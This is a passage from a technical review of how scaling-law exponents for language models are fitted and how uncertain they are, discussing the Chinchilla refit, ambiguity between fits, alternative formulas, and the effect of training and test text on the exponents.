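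A wrong estimate of the irreducible loss is another possible explanation, since a floor that is too low shrinks the exponent. A rough calculation suggests that the estimate would have to be very wrong. If the refitted Chinchilla law were true and an analyst set the floor at 0.5 nats instead of 1.8, the apparent exponent would be about 0.10 at $10^{18}$ FLOP. It would fall from 0.13 at the bottom of Porian and colleagues' compute range to 0.07 at the top, so the points would curve away from the fitted line. Their fit shows no such curvature. It also extrapolated well to one further run, a 901-million-parameter model trained with $8 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, although that run used only about three times the highest compute budget in the grid.

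## How precisely can an exponent be measured?

Porian and colleagues' loss exponent of about 0.1 conflicts with the refitted Chinchilla value of 0.178 only if the errors on both numbers are small enough. Researchers estimate an exponent by training models at a range of scales, recording each model's final loss, and searching for the constants that bring a formula closest to those losses. The search can fail to find the best constants. Even when it succeeds, several sets of constants may fit almost equally well but have quite different exponents.

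### The standard fitting procedure

The usual recipe is the third of the three methods in Hoffmann and colleagues' study. It compares the predicted loss $\hat{L}$ with the measured loss $L$ of each run on a logarithmic scale:

$$z = \log \hat{L}(N,D) - \log L$$

A residual $z$ of 0.01 means that the formula overshoots by about 1 per cent. Each residual then incurs a penalty called the Huber loss, with $\delta = 0.001$:

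$$\text{Huber}_\delta(z) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}z^2 & \text{if } |z| \le \delta \\ \delta\left(|z| - \tfrac{1}{2}\delta\right) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The Huber loss grows with the square of residuals below 0.1 per cent and roughly in proportion to larger ones. A run that the formula misses by 10 per cent therefore counts about ten times as much as one that it misses by 1 per cent. With squared errors it would count a hundred times as much, so the Huber loss stops a few failed runs from pulling the curve far.

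The best fit is the set of five constants ($E$, $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$) with the lowest total penalty. No closed formula gives it, and the penalty can have many local minima, so the recipe starts from a grid of 4,500 initial guesses. From each guess, an algorithm called L-BFGS uses estimates of the penalty's slope and curvature to lower the penalty step by step, until further steps barely reduce it. The analyst keeps the end point with the lowest penalty.

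### Why the constants trade off

Two curves of the form $L = E + K\,(C/10^{18})^{-\gamma}$ can have different exponents and still stay close between $10^{18}$ and $10^{21}$ FLOP if their other constants also differ. One example is the curve with the refitted Chinchilla values, $E = 1.817$, $K = 1.671$ and $\gamma = 0.178$, and a second curve with $E = 1.642$, $K = 1.833$ and a lower exponent, $\gamma = 0.150$.

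| Compute (FLOP) | Loss with $\gamma = 0.178$ | Loss with $\gamma = 0.150$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{18}$ | 3.488 | 3.475 | −0.4% |
| $10^{19}$ | 2.926 | 2.940 | +0.5% |
| $10^{20}$ | 2.553 | 2.561 | +0.3% |
| $10^{21}$ | 2.306 | 2.292 | −0.6% |
| $10^{22}$ | 2.141 | 2.102 | −1.8% |
| $10^{23}$ | 2.032 | 1.968 | −3.2% |
| $10^{24}$ | 1.960 | 1.873 | −4.4% |

An analyst with runs only up to $10^{21}$ FLOP could not distinguish the curves using ten runs with a scatter of 1 per cent. Several hundred runs might be enough, because the gap has a consistent pattern, with the second curve below the first at both ends of the range and above it in the middle. Beyond the range the curves separate, and the second reaches a loss of 1.960 with about one eighth of the compute the first needs. The second curve gives the more optimistic forecast despite its lower exponent, because its floor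 is also lower.

The coefficients compensate in a similar way. At $10^{11}$ tokens, raising $\beta$ by 0.02 multiplies $D^{\beta}$ by 1.66, so $B$ has to rise by about two thirds to keep the data penalty the same. The irreducible loss, $E$, is especially hard to estimate. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to how easily the other constants shift to offset a change in $E$, which leaves a wide range of nearly equivalent fits.

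### What the Chinchilla runs support

The best-documented failure of the standard procedure occurred in the study that introduced it, by Hoffmann and colleagues. Besiroglu and colleagues, at the research organisation Epoch AI, recovered 245 of that study's runs from a scatter plot. Each point's position gave the compute and model size, and its colour gave the loss. The colour scale had 256 steps, so the recovered losses were accurate only to about 0.01 nats. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter and unusually high losses, then fitted the other 240.

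They estimated the standard errors by bootstrapping. They drew 240 runs at random from the original 240, with repeats allowed, and refitted the law to that sample. They did this 4,000 times and measured how much the constants varied. The table's values of $a$ and $\gamma$ follow from $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by the formulas given earlier.

| Constant | Original fit | Refit, 240 runs | Standard error of refit | Refit, all 245 runs |
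|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 | 0.345 |
| $\beta$ | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 | 0.452 |
| $E$ | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 | 1.89 |
| $a$ | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.57 |
| $\gamma$ | 0.155 | 0.178 | | 0.196 |

The published constants fitted the data poorly for two reasons, the larger of which was rounding. Hoffmann and colleagues printed $\beta$ as 0.28, but a comment in the paper's source file gives 0.2849. At $10^{11}$ tokens, this difference changes the data penalty by 13 per cent. Restoring the missing digits raised the log-likelihood, where higher means a better fit, from 562 to 838, compared with 880 for the refit.

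The last 42 points are still far more than chance would produce, and they matter most for the exponents, because restoring the digits leaves $\beta$ at 0.285. Hoffmann's team confirmed the cause after Besiroglu and colleagues published the first version of their paper. The original code averaged the Huber penalties over the runs instead of adding them. This made the quantity being minimized several hundred times smaller, so the improvements fell below the optimizer's stopping threshold while the constants were still far from their best values.

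The same fault made the original estimate look far more precise than it was. In Hoffmann and colleagues' bootstrap, the optimizer stopped close to its starting point every time, so the resampled estimates hardly varied. They reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for $a$, a width of 0.001. The refit has a standard error of 0.018, which implies an 80 per cent interval about 0.05 wide. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval fifty times narrower would take 2,500 times as many runs, or 600,000 instead of 240, and Hoffmann and colleagues had somewhat more than 400.

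Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, tested whether reading losses from colours had added noise and widened the refit's interval. They used a program that reads marker coordinates directly from a figure's drawing instructions, and recovered 115 runs from another plot in the Chinchilla paper that shows loss on an axis. Their refit put $a$ at about 0.50, with an interval about 0.045 wide, so coarse colour-reading does not explain the width. They also reproduced the narrow interval by starting every bootstrap refit from the solution already found, which fits the original team's explanation. Their work checks how well the data were recovered, but it does not measure the exponent independently, since the runs come from the same experiments.

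The refit's standard errors for $\alpha$ and $\beta$ also give a rough standard error for $\gamma$. It is about 0.007 if the errors in $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are independent, and about 0.010 if they rise and fall together, as uncertainty about the floor would make them do. Two independent ladders of this quality would therefore need to differ by 0.02 to 0.03 in $\gamma$ before the difference exceeded twice its standard error. Random scatter in the Chinchilla runs is too small to explain the difference between 0.178 and Porian and colleagues' 0.1.

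That calculation assumes that both the formula and the selection of runs are correct. The five excluded runs make up only 2 per cent of the data, yet restoring them raises $\beta$ by more than four of its original standard errors and $\gamma$ by 0.018. (The appendix with this second fit gives $a$ as 0.512, but the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ reported there imply 0.57.) A bootstrap of the 240 remaining runs cannot capture this uncertainty because it never samples the excluded five.

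For a developer, the main practical effect is on the split between parameters and tokens. At Chinchilla's scale, the original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, while the refit is consistent with the 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues used. At $10^{26}$ FLOP and above, Besiroglu and colleagues find that their refit is consistent with any ratio from 4 to 40.

### Fits that agree on the data and disagree later

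An optimizer that runs to completion still returns only one set of constants. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) examined how different the alternatives could be for four published ladders: 123 Chinchilla runs (again recovered from a figure), 133 runs from Meta's Llama 3 project, 149 from Apple, and 81 from Delphi, an open set of models trained by the Marin project.

For each ladder, they applied the standard recipe with 3,125 starting points and recorded the penalty of the resulting fit. They then searched for other constants that fitted the existing runs at least as well, meaning with an equal or lower penalty, and picked the two sets that predicted the highest and lowest loss at 300 times the ladder's largest compute. All predictions assumed 20 tokens per parameter. The compute needed to reach a target loss differed between these two fits by a factor of 14 to 146, depending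 on the ladder.

These figures are ranges between extremes and carry no probabilities, so the truth may well lie near the middle. Their width depends on the optimizer as well as the data. The standard fits had penalties between 2 and 180 per cent above the true minimum, and the higher a fit's penalty, the more room there is for alternatives that do at least as well. If the optimizer had found the exact minimum, only fits that tied with it would have remained. The range of 14 to 146 therefore reflects the uncertainty left by current fitting practice, and the data themselves may leave less. However, Mlodozeniec and Frei found the extremes by local search, which can miss some, so the ranges for "at least as good" fits could be wider.

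Using more starting points usually narrowed the ranges. On the Llama 3 ladder, however, a grid of 32 starting points led to a better fit than the grid of 3,125.

To separate poor optimization from real ambiguity, an analyst needs to know the lowest penalty that any constants could reach. Mlodozeniec and Frei obtain it by rewriting the law relative to the smallest model and the smallest token count in the ladder:

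$$L = E + P\,r^{\,s} + Q\,q^{\,t}, \qquad s = \log\frac{N}{N_{\min}}, \quad t = \log\frac{D}{D_{\min}}$$

Here $P$ is the size penalty of the smallest model, $Q$ is the data penalty at the smallest token count, $r = e^{-\alpha}$ and $q = e^{-\beta}$. Since $s$ and $t$ are at least zero for every run in the ladder, raising any of the five constants never lowers a prediction.

This lets the algorithm rule out whole regions at once. Each region is a box that contains a range of values for each constant. The corner with all the lowest values gives the lowest prediction for every run, and the opposite corner gives the highest. If a measured loss falls outside that interval, every set of constants in the box must miss it by at least the distance to the interval's edge. Adding up the penalties for these misses gives a lower bound on the total penalty anywhere in the box. The algorithm discards a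 box if its bound is worse than the best fit so far, and otherwise splits it in two and repeats the calculation. It stops when no remaining box could improve on the best fit by more than a chosen tolerance, which proves that the fit is nearly optimal.

The near-optimal set contains every choice of constants whose penalty is within a given tolerance of the minimum. A variant of the algorithm finds guaranteed bounds on the highest and lowest predictions from this set. Mlodozeniec and Frei demonstrated it on ten synthetic losses between $10^{17}$ and $10^{21}$ FLOP, with 2 per cent noise. Two fits of a three-constant law, both certified to be within 1 per cent of the lowest possible penalty, differed by a factor of 74.6 in the compute they predicted would be needed to reach a given loss when extrapolated to 300 times the range of the data.

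This proves that near-perfect optimization does not always remove the ambiguity, but the case is artificial. Mlodozeniec and Frei took the losses from a curve whose exponent changes from 0.47 to 0.33 partway along, which they designed so that several fits would do well. On the real ladders, they could not certify the five-constant law's predictions to a useful tolerance within their computing budget. It is still unknown how much ambiguity the real data would leave after perfect optimization.

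### Parabolas fitted to IsoFLOP curves

The IsoFLOP method avoids the trade-off with $E$ but has an error of its own. To locate the minimum of each curve, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a parabola to loss against the logarithm of model size. But if the standard law holds, an IsoFLOP curve is not a parabola. With $u = \ln(N/N_{\text{opt}})$, its shape is

$$\frac{L - E}{L_{\text{opt}} - E} = \frac{\beta e^{-\alpha u} + \alpha e^{\beta u}}{\alpha + \beta}$$

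When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ, one side of the loss curve rises faster than the other, which shifts the fitted parabola's minimum away from the true optimum. Czech and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Mlodozeniec and Frei, found systematic bias when experimenters sample a wide or off-centre range of model sizes, and when the two exponents are unequal.

The right-hand side of the equation doesn't depend on the budget, so if the experimenter samples the same range around the optimum every time, this bias changes each estimate of the best size by the same factor and leaves $a$ unaffected. The exponent changes if the sampled range shifts relative to the optimum as the budget grows. Suppose that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both about 0.36 and that the model sizes extend a factor of four either side of a central size. If this central size is a third of the optimum at the lowest budget and three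 times the optimum at a budget 500 times higher, the parabolas misplace the optimum by about 5 per cent in opposite directions. The estimate of $a$ then rises by about 0.015, nearly as much as the standard error of the Chinchilla refit. The effect is much smaller in a well-centred experiment.

### The choice of formula

The standard law adds a size penalty to a data penalty, which means that the benefit of a larger model doesn't depend on how much text it reads. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 formula did link the two. Videau and colleagues, at Meta, combine the approaches by raising the sum of the penalties to a power $k$:

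$$L = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{k}$$

With $k = 1$ this is the standard law. With $k$ below 1, extra parameters bring a larger gain when the model also has more text. The power leaves the optimal split between $N$ and $D$ where it was for given $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but the loss exponent becomes

$$\gamma = k\,\frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

Videau and colleagues fitted both formulas to two large grids of runs. Farseer is a public set of 404 combinations of model size and token count, and SK-Grid is their own set of 134. They fitted each grid twice, once using runs from across the grid and once using only its low-compute edges, where either the model or the token count is small. The values of $\gamma$ below follow from their fitted constants.

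| Runs used in the fit | Standard law: $E$ | Standard law: $\gamma$ | Coupled law: $E$ | Coupled law: $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer, full grid | 0.45 | 0.127 | 0.03 | 0.072 |
| Farseer, edges only | 0.59 | 0.149 | 0.05 | 0.073 |
| SK-Grid, full grid | 1.75 | 0.162 | 1.14 | 0.105 |
| SK-Grid, edges only | 2.16 | 0.213 | 1.18 | 0.107 |

On the same full set of runs, changing the formula lowers $\gamma$ by 0.055 on Farseer and by 0.057 on SK-Grid. Both shifts are more than five times the standard error estimated above for the Chinchilla refit, so exponents of 0.10 and 0.16 from different formulas can describe the same models. When the fit uses only the edges, the coupled law's $\gamma$ hardly changes, while the standard law's rises by 0.02 on Farseer and 0.05 on SK-Grid. The SK-Grid edge fits deserve less weight because the coefficient $A$ ended at the limit Videau and colleagues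 set for it in both.

The law that better predicts runs outside the fit deserves more trust. On SK-Grid, the coupled law had an average error of 0.7 per cent on three held-out runs at about $10^{22}$ FLOP, ten times the grid's maximum, compared with 5.2 per cent for the standard law. On Farseer's seven largest held-out runs, the two laws had similar errors, at 2.3 and 2.5 per cent, although the coupled law was much more accurate when only the model size or only the token count was beyond the fitted range. On the original Chinchilla data, $k$ was 0.77, much closer to 1, and neither law was consistently more accurate.

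Videau and colleagues caution that how a laboratory sets learning rates and batch sizes can change the apparent coupling, so $k$ may not be a property of language modelling either. They also do not take the near-zero floor on Farseer literally, because $k$ and $E$ trade off and no run is large enough to separate them. The coupled law predicts better on the newer grids, but the value of $\gamma$ remains unsettled.

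The choice of formula also affects allocation. For Farseer's models at $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, the estimated optimal ratio is about 380 tokens per parameter under the standard law and between 20 and 40 under the coupled law. Two estimates that Videau and colleagues made from the local slopes of the measured losses, without assuming either formula, also fall between 20 and 40.

### The choice of runs and the habits of the field

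Even when the formula is fixed, the choice of runs can change the result. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) refitted three collections of runs, changing one decision at a time. When they kept only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the fitted law gave an optimum below 18 for budgets above $10^{22}$ FLOP. When they kept only runs with at least 22, it gave an optimum above 22. Experimenters who train only models near the optimum they expect are therefore likely to get a fit that confirms their expectation.

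Limiting one collection to models of up to about 100 million parameters also greatly shifted the recommended ratio. Using one learning rate for every model size, instead of tuning it for each, caused a large shift too, which agrees with the corrections to the Kaplan study. Changing the penalty function usually mattered less, but the recommended model sizes still varied widely.

Their experiments with starting points showed a problem similar to the error in the Chinchilla fit. On the runs that Besiroglu and colleagues had recovered, a search that started from the constants published by Hoffmann and colleagues ended very close to those constants. A search from the full grid of starting points found different constants that fit better. A replication that starts from the published constants may therefore return them even if they are wrong.

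Readers often cannot check for such problems. Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws, 45 of which reported a fitted law. Only 28 described how they fitted the curve, 19 released their analysis code, and 17 provided the losses or the models. Among papers that stated the number of data points, most used fewer than 50. Only 13 of the 51 trained any model above 2 billion parameters. The survey also found that many analysts fit a straight line to the logarithms. This fit has no separate term for the loss floor, so it gives the slope of the total loss, where a reader may expect $\gamma$.

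### A test for claims that exponents differ

Suppose a researcher trains one ladder with an old method and another with a new one, and reports a higher exponent for the new method. Because the fitted constants trade off against one another, the two exponents alone cannot establish a difference. A better test fits the smaller runs of both ladders twice, first with separate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method, then with shared $\alpha$ and $\beta$ but separate $A$ and $B$. The methods should also share $E$ if their losses are measured on the same text with the same tokenizer, because the entropy of the text does not depend on how a model was trained.

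The researcher then uses both fits to predict the loss of larger runs that were left out of the fitting. The exponents count as different only if the shared-exponent fit predicts these runs clearly worse. Comparing the fits on the smaller runs would be a much weaker test, because separate exponents add free constants and so can never fit those runs worse.

The held-out runs should be well above the fitted range, because the curves can be hard to tell apart within it. The two curves in the earlier example differ by at most about 0.014 nats within their fitted range, by 0.039 at ten times its upper end, and by 0.064 at a hundred times. "Clearly worse" should also mean worse by more than the loss varies between runs that differ only in random seed. Such repeated runs are seldom available. For example, each loss in the four ladders that Mlodozeniec and Frei studied comes from a single run.

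If the shared exponent predicts the larger runs equally well, the exponents may still differ by too little for the ladders to detect. With two ladders as good as the Chinchilla runs, a real difference of 0.01 in $\gamma$ would probably go undetected. Yet over a millionfold increase in compute, that difference would change the remaining reducible loss by about 13 per cent.

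## Does the exponent depend on the training text and the tokenizer?

The exponent could depend on the text used to train the model or the text used to measure its loss, and the two need not be similar. The tokenizer further complicates comparisons because it sets the units for both the loss and the amount of data. If Liu and Gore's universality hypothesis is right, changing the training text, the evaluation text, or the tokenizer would not change the exponents of current language models.

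### Artificial and simplified languages

The exponent can clearly depend on the text if the text is strange enough. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained small transformers on a series of increasingly realistic languages. The simplest was a bigram language, in which each token depends only on the one before it. To make it, they counted the pairs of adjacent tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, dropped the rarest pairs, and generated new sequences from the remaining 33 million. The next two languages consisted of text generated by a one-layer and a two-layer transformer trained on FineWeb-Edu. The last was FineWeb-Edu itself.

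They fitted loss against model size separately at each token count, and loss against token count separately at each model size, rather than fitting one formula to all the runs. Each fit had its own loss floor. The table gives the average exponents and their standard deviations across these fits. The values of $\gamma$ are approximate because they are calculated from these averages with the usual formula.

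| Training text | Estimated entropy per token | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram language | 5.40 | 0.98 ± 0.10 | 0.55 ± 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Output of a one-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 ± 0.06 | 0.47 ± 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Output of a two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 ± 0.09 | 0.46 ± 0.05 | 0.24 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.18 | 0.35 ± 0.06 | 0.51 ± 0.02 | 0.21 |

The model-size exponent falls at every step, while the data exponent stays near one half. However, the last row differs from the others in training setup as well as text. For the simplified languages, Barkeshli and colleagues used "maximal update parametrization", a rule for adjusting a network's initial values and learning rates to its width, and trained on batches of 100 sequences of 50 tokens each. For the FineWeb-Edu runs in the table, they used the standard parametrization and batches of 512 sequences of 100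 tokens each.

They also trained on FineWeb-Edu with the settings they used for the simplified languages, and $\alpha$ was about 0.5, the same as for the two-layer transformer's text. With equal settings, $\alpha$ therefore drops sharply from the bigram language to the one-layer transformer's output, then hardly changes from there to real web pages. Changing the settings moves $\alpha$ by about 0.15 on the same text, more than the difference between the one-layer transformer's output and real web pages under equal settings.

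The networks being trained may also limit what this experiment can detect. Text generated by a four-layer transformer gave nearly the same exponents as text from a two-layer one, and Barkeshli and colleagues suspect that the two-layer networks they trained could not learn the difference between the two kinds of text.

They found large differences in the exponents among even simpler sequences. These were random walks on a graph, in which each node is a token and the next token is a randomly chosen neighbour of the current one. On a random graph of about 8,000 nodes and 50,000 edges, $\alpha$ was 1.03 and $\beta$ was 0.75. On a graph of 1,000 nodes and 5,000 edges, generated the same way, they were 0.67 and 0.68. A transformer's design alone therefore does not determine its exponents.

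Pandey (2024), in *gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws*, varied the text by generating each dataset from a different artificial grammar. The grammars ranged from one with 20 symbols and very short rules to one with 2,000 symbols and rules up to 30 symbols long. He measured each dataset's complexity by compressing it with gzip, a standard program that saves space by replacing repeated strings. For each dataset, he trained models of six sizes, from 4.2 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on six amounts of text, from 100,000 to 100 million tokens.

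| Compressed size as share of original | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | $E$ | $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.05 | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| 0.23 | 0.88 | 1.06 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 3.2 | 0.11 |

Pandey prints four of the five loss floors $E$ as negative numbers, including −1,693, although a loss cannot be below zero. The printed $A$, $B$ and $E$ are almost certainly natural logarithms, which the standard fitting code works with. If the printed $A$ for the simplest grammar were the coefficient itself, the smallest model's limited size would add only about two millionths of a nat to its loss. The table therefore gives the exponentials of the printed $E$ values. Even then, the fourth floor is zero, although a grammar with random choices has positive entropy, and the third is lower than the second. The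 fits have not determined $E$ well, so the individual exponents deserve little trust.

The overall trend is harder to dismiss, because $\gamma$ falls by a factor of five. Pandey also ruled out the possibility that the exponents fell because the more complex grammars had larger vocabularies. When he fixed the vocabulary at 300 symbols and varied the other properties of the grammar, the exponents still fell as the text became harder to compress. They did not shift significantly across three quite different grammars with similar compressibility, though three datasets are too few to establish much.

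Pandey concluded that compressibility predicts the exponents, and that developers should give more of their compute to data when their text is hard to compress. Barkeshli and colleagues' results suggest otherwise. The exponents fall as the text becomes less predictable in Pandey's series, but the least predictable text in Barkeshli and colleagues' series, the bigram language, has the highest exponents. In both series, the exponents fall as the rules that generate the text become more elaborate. Gzip measures how repetitive a text is, not how elaborate its rules are, so it is a doubtful guide to the exponent of a natural text.

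Neither study refutes the universality hypothesis, which concerns models of ordinary language. A developer choosing between two web collections needs to know whether much smaller differences in text also change the exponent.

### Filtered, deduplicated and rewritten web text

Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), a group led from Meta, ran the largest experiment on this question in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*. They built QualityPajama, a collection of 23 versions of the same web crawl. For 14 versions, they filtered out offensive pages, badly formatted pages, duplicates, or pages with a particular sentence length or PageRank (a score based on how many other pages link to a page). For the other nine, a 7-billion-parameter language model rewrote pages as encyclopedia-style articles, questions and answers, or textbook chapters, which the group used alone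 or mixed with the original pages. They trained more than 2,000 models, of 100 million to 8 billion parameters, and concluded that filtering and rewriting change exponents as well as coefficients.

Here, $\alpha$ goes with model size and $\beta$ with data, as in the paper's allocation formula and the fitted formula in its appendix. The formula in the paper's background section swaps the two. The table shows eight of the twelve filtered datasets for which the paper lists exponents. The last two columns follow from $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

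| Dataset | $\alpha$ (model size) | $\beta$ (data) | $a$ | $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-stage perplexity filter only | 0.351 | 0.254 | 0.42 | 0.147 |
| Offensive pages also removed | 0.434 | 0.198 | 0.31 | 0.136 |
| Badly formatted pages also removed | 0.410 | 0.195 | 0.32 | 0.132 |
| ... then only high-PageRank pages kept | 0.350 | 0.183 | 0.34 | 0.120 |
| ... or exact duplicates removed | 0.350 | 0.209 | 0.37 | 0.131 |
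| ... or near-duplicates removed, strict match | 0.339 | 0.239 | 0.41 | 0.140 |
| ... or near-duplicates removed, loose match | 0.363 | 0.217 | 0.37 | 0.136 |
| Exact duplicates removed, long sentences kept | 0.411 | 0.183 | 0.31 | 0.127 |

Across all twelve, $\alpha$ ranges from 0.34 to 0.43 and $\beta$ from 0.18 to 0.25. The loss exponent varies less, from 0.120 to 0.147. If that difference were real, a thousandfold increase in compute would leave 44 per cent of the reducible loss with an exponent of 0.120 and 36 per cent with an exponent of 0.147.

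Twelve datasets with identical exponents could plausibly have produced differences about this large by chance. The refit of the Chinchilla runs used 240 runs and had a standard error of 0.02 for each of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Ardalani and colleagues trained about 100 models per dataset, so with the same scatter their standard errors would be about 0.03. The standard deviation across the twelve datasets is 0.031 for $\alpha$ and 0.023 for $\beta$. For $\gamma$ it is 0.008, while the expected standard error of a single estimate is 0.011 to 0.015. This comparison is rough because the scatter may differ between the two studies.

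Ardalani and colleagues also found that datasets with higher exponents tend to have higher coefficients. Among the filtered datasets, the rank correlation is 0.88 between $A$ and $\alpha$ and 0.96 between $B$ and $\beta$. Among the rewritten datasets, the correlations are 0.93 and 0.97. They interpret this as a real tradeoff, in which an intervention that makes the curve steeper also raises its starting level.

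Fitting error would produce the same pattern, because a change in a coefficient can offset a change in its exponent. Some correlation is nearly inevitable, since $B$ is the formula's data penalty for a single token, which is eight orders of magnitude below the smallest run. If two curves lie close together over the measured range, the steeper one will be higher when extrapolated that far back. So we cannot tell from the correlation whether the exponents really differ.

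The fitted floors are another reason for doubt. In an appendix, Ardalani and colleagues scored models from each of the 23 training sets on 13 test texts and fitted the standard law to each of the 299 combinations. In 59 per cent of them, the floor $E$ was below 0.1, a value they recognise as impossible in theory. Even when the training and test texts came from the same source, $E$ fell to zero unless the fit included models of at least 2 billion parameters and runs of at least 5 billion tokens.

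A floor that collapses to zero lowers the fitted exponents. One of their fits, for web text without rewriting, has a floor of 1.42 and a $\beta$ of 0.32, and its data penalty falls from 5.4 at 1 billion tokens to 1.7 at 40 billion. With a floor of zero, the penalty would have included the missing 1.42 at both ends, and the apparent $\beta$ over that range would have been about 0.22. An error in the floor can thus shift $\beta$ by more than it varies across the filtered datasets.

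Ardalani and colleagues tried to correct for this by adding a term to the fit that pulls $E$ towards a value calculated from the word statistics of the training and test texts. The pull is stronger when the two texts differ more. Adding the term reduced the share of collapsed floors from 59 to 3 per cent. The curves for different filters remained separate across the test texts, and Ardalani and colleagues take this as evidence that the exponents really shift.

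That is the best evidence for the claim, but it has two weaknesses. The losses on all 13 test texts come from the same trained models, so if chance made one dataset's runs unusual, the effect could appear on every test. The correction also pulls $E$ towards a different value for each training set. Since $E$ trades off against the exponents, the correction could create differences in the exponents between datasets as well as remove them.

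The filters' rankings are not very consistent across test texts either. If one filter gave a higher $\beta$ than another, it should do so on most test texts. For the filtered datasets, the average rank correlation between test texts is only 0.46 for $\alpha$ and 0.32 for $\beta$. For the rewritten datasets it is 0.76 and 0.91, so rewriting probably changes the exponents systematically. In the question-and-answer series, $\alpha$ rises from 0.38 for the original web text to 0.47 for the fully rewritten text, while $\beta$ falls from 0.32 to 0.29. These changes nearly cancel in the loss exponent, which goes from 0.174 to 0.180. A mixture of two thirds rewritten text and one third original text gives a loss exponent of 0.198.

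The gap between these values and the lower ones for filtered text cannot be attributed to rewriting, because the original web text, without any rewriting, already has a $\gamma$ of 0.174 in this series. Ardalani and colleagues also trained on up to 200 billion tokens in the rewriting experiments, compared with 40 billion for the filters. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 40 billion tokens, the plotted fits imply a loss of about 4.4 for the original web text in the rewriting series and about 8 for one of the filtered sets, so the two groups of curves probably do not describe losses on the same test text.

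Ardalani and colleagues report bootstrap uncertainties in the appendix, but none beside the exponents in their table. They also never fit a law in which the datasets share $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so they lack the best test for distinguishing a change in exponent from a change in level. That test would have to let $E$ differ between datasets as well as $A$ and $B$, because even unlimited training on one kind of text may not teach a model to predict another kind perfectly. The lowest achievable loss on a common test text can therefore depend on the training text.

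Another weakness is that all the models used the same peak learning rate and batches of about 1 million tokens. The shortest runs, of 100 million tokens, therefore had only about 100 updates. Porian and colleagues' corrections to the Kaplan study suggest that such settings distort exponents. The distortion should be similar for every dataset, so it casts more doubt on the exponents' values than on the differences between datasets.

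Extrapolating the fits increases the uncertainty. At the compute budget of Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, Ardalani and colleagues find that the best tokens-per-parameter ratio varies by a factor of up to 182 between filters. That budget is about 20,000 times larger than that of an 8-billion-parameter run on 40 billion tokens, the upper limit of their filtering experiments. A small error in the allocation exponent would produce much of that variation.

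Their practical advice depends less on the exponents, because cleaning the data can be very valuable even if it lowers the loss curve without changing its exponent. Removing exact duplicates discarded 17 per cent of the text and, according to their fitted curves, reduced the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of about 100. In the table, $\gamma$ is nearly the same before removal (0.132) and after it (0.131).

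### The same text at two laboratories

DeepSeek had already claimed that better data raises the allocation exponent. According to Porian and colleagues, DeepSeek repeated the IsoFLOP analysis on several datasets and obtained an exponent of 0.578 on OpenWebText2 and one close to Hoffmann and colleagues' on its main dataset. It attributed the higher exponent to OpenWebText2's higher quality. The proposed reason is that clear, logical text is easier to predict after enough training, so extra compute is better used for a larger model than for more text.

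On the same dataset, Porian and colleagues' fully corrected experiment gave an exponent of 0.518, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.49 to 0.54, compared with 0.497 on RefinedWeb. Their estimates for the two datasets differ by 0.02, which is less than the 0.06 difference between their estimate and DeepSeek's on the same dataset. This suggests that DeepSeek's high value comes from something other than the quality of the text.

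Porian and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's result on OpenWebText2 comes from repeated text. The dataset has only about 30 billion tokens, and DeepSeek's compute budgets were probably large enough that its longer runs went through it more than once. Models usually learn less from repeated text than from new text. At the highest budgets, extra tokens would then improve the model less than the law assumes, and the best model size would be larger. Since the smaller runs would not be affected, the line relating model size to compute would become steeper. This is a conjecture, because they did not train models on repeated text to test it.

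The QualityPajama results do not support DeepSeek's explanation either. The least filtered dataset has the highest allocation exponent, 0.42, and removing offensive pages lowers it to 0.31. If better text reliably favoured larger models, the exponent should have risen. "Quality" may be too loose a term for predicting an exponent, because filtering out offensive language, removing duplicates and selecting pages that Reddit users liked change a dataset in different ways.

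### The text on which loss is measured

The choice of test text can change the measured slope even if the trained models stay the same. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 transformers with $10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ FLOP each, using the same recipe on three collections: openly licensed text, filtered web pages, and a mixture of web pages and machine-written text. They measured how fast the loss of the compute-optimal models fell on different test texts.

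One set of test texts came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and was used to measure how well the models predicted the correct answers. For models trained on the mixture, the hundredfold increase in compute reduced the loss from 2.45 to 1.56 bits per byte on science and engineering questions, and from 3.16 to 1.61 on humanities questions. The same models therefore have average total-loss slopes of about 0.098 on science and engineering and 0.146 on humanities.

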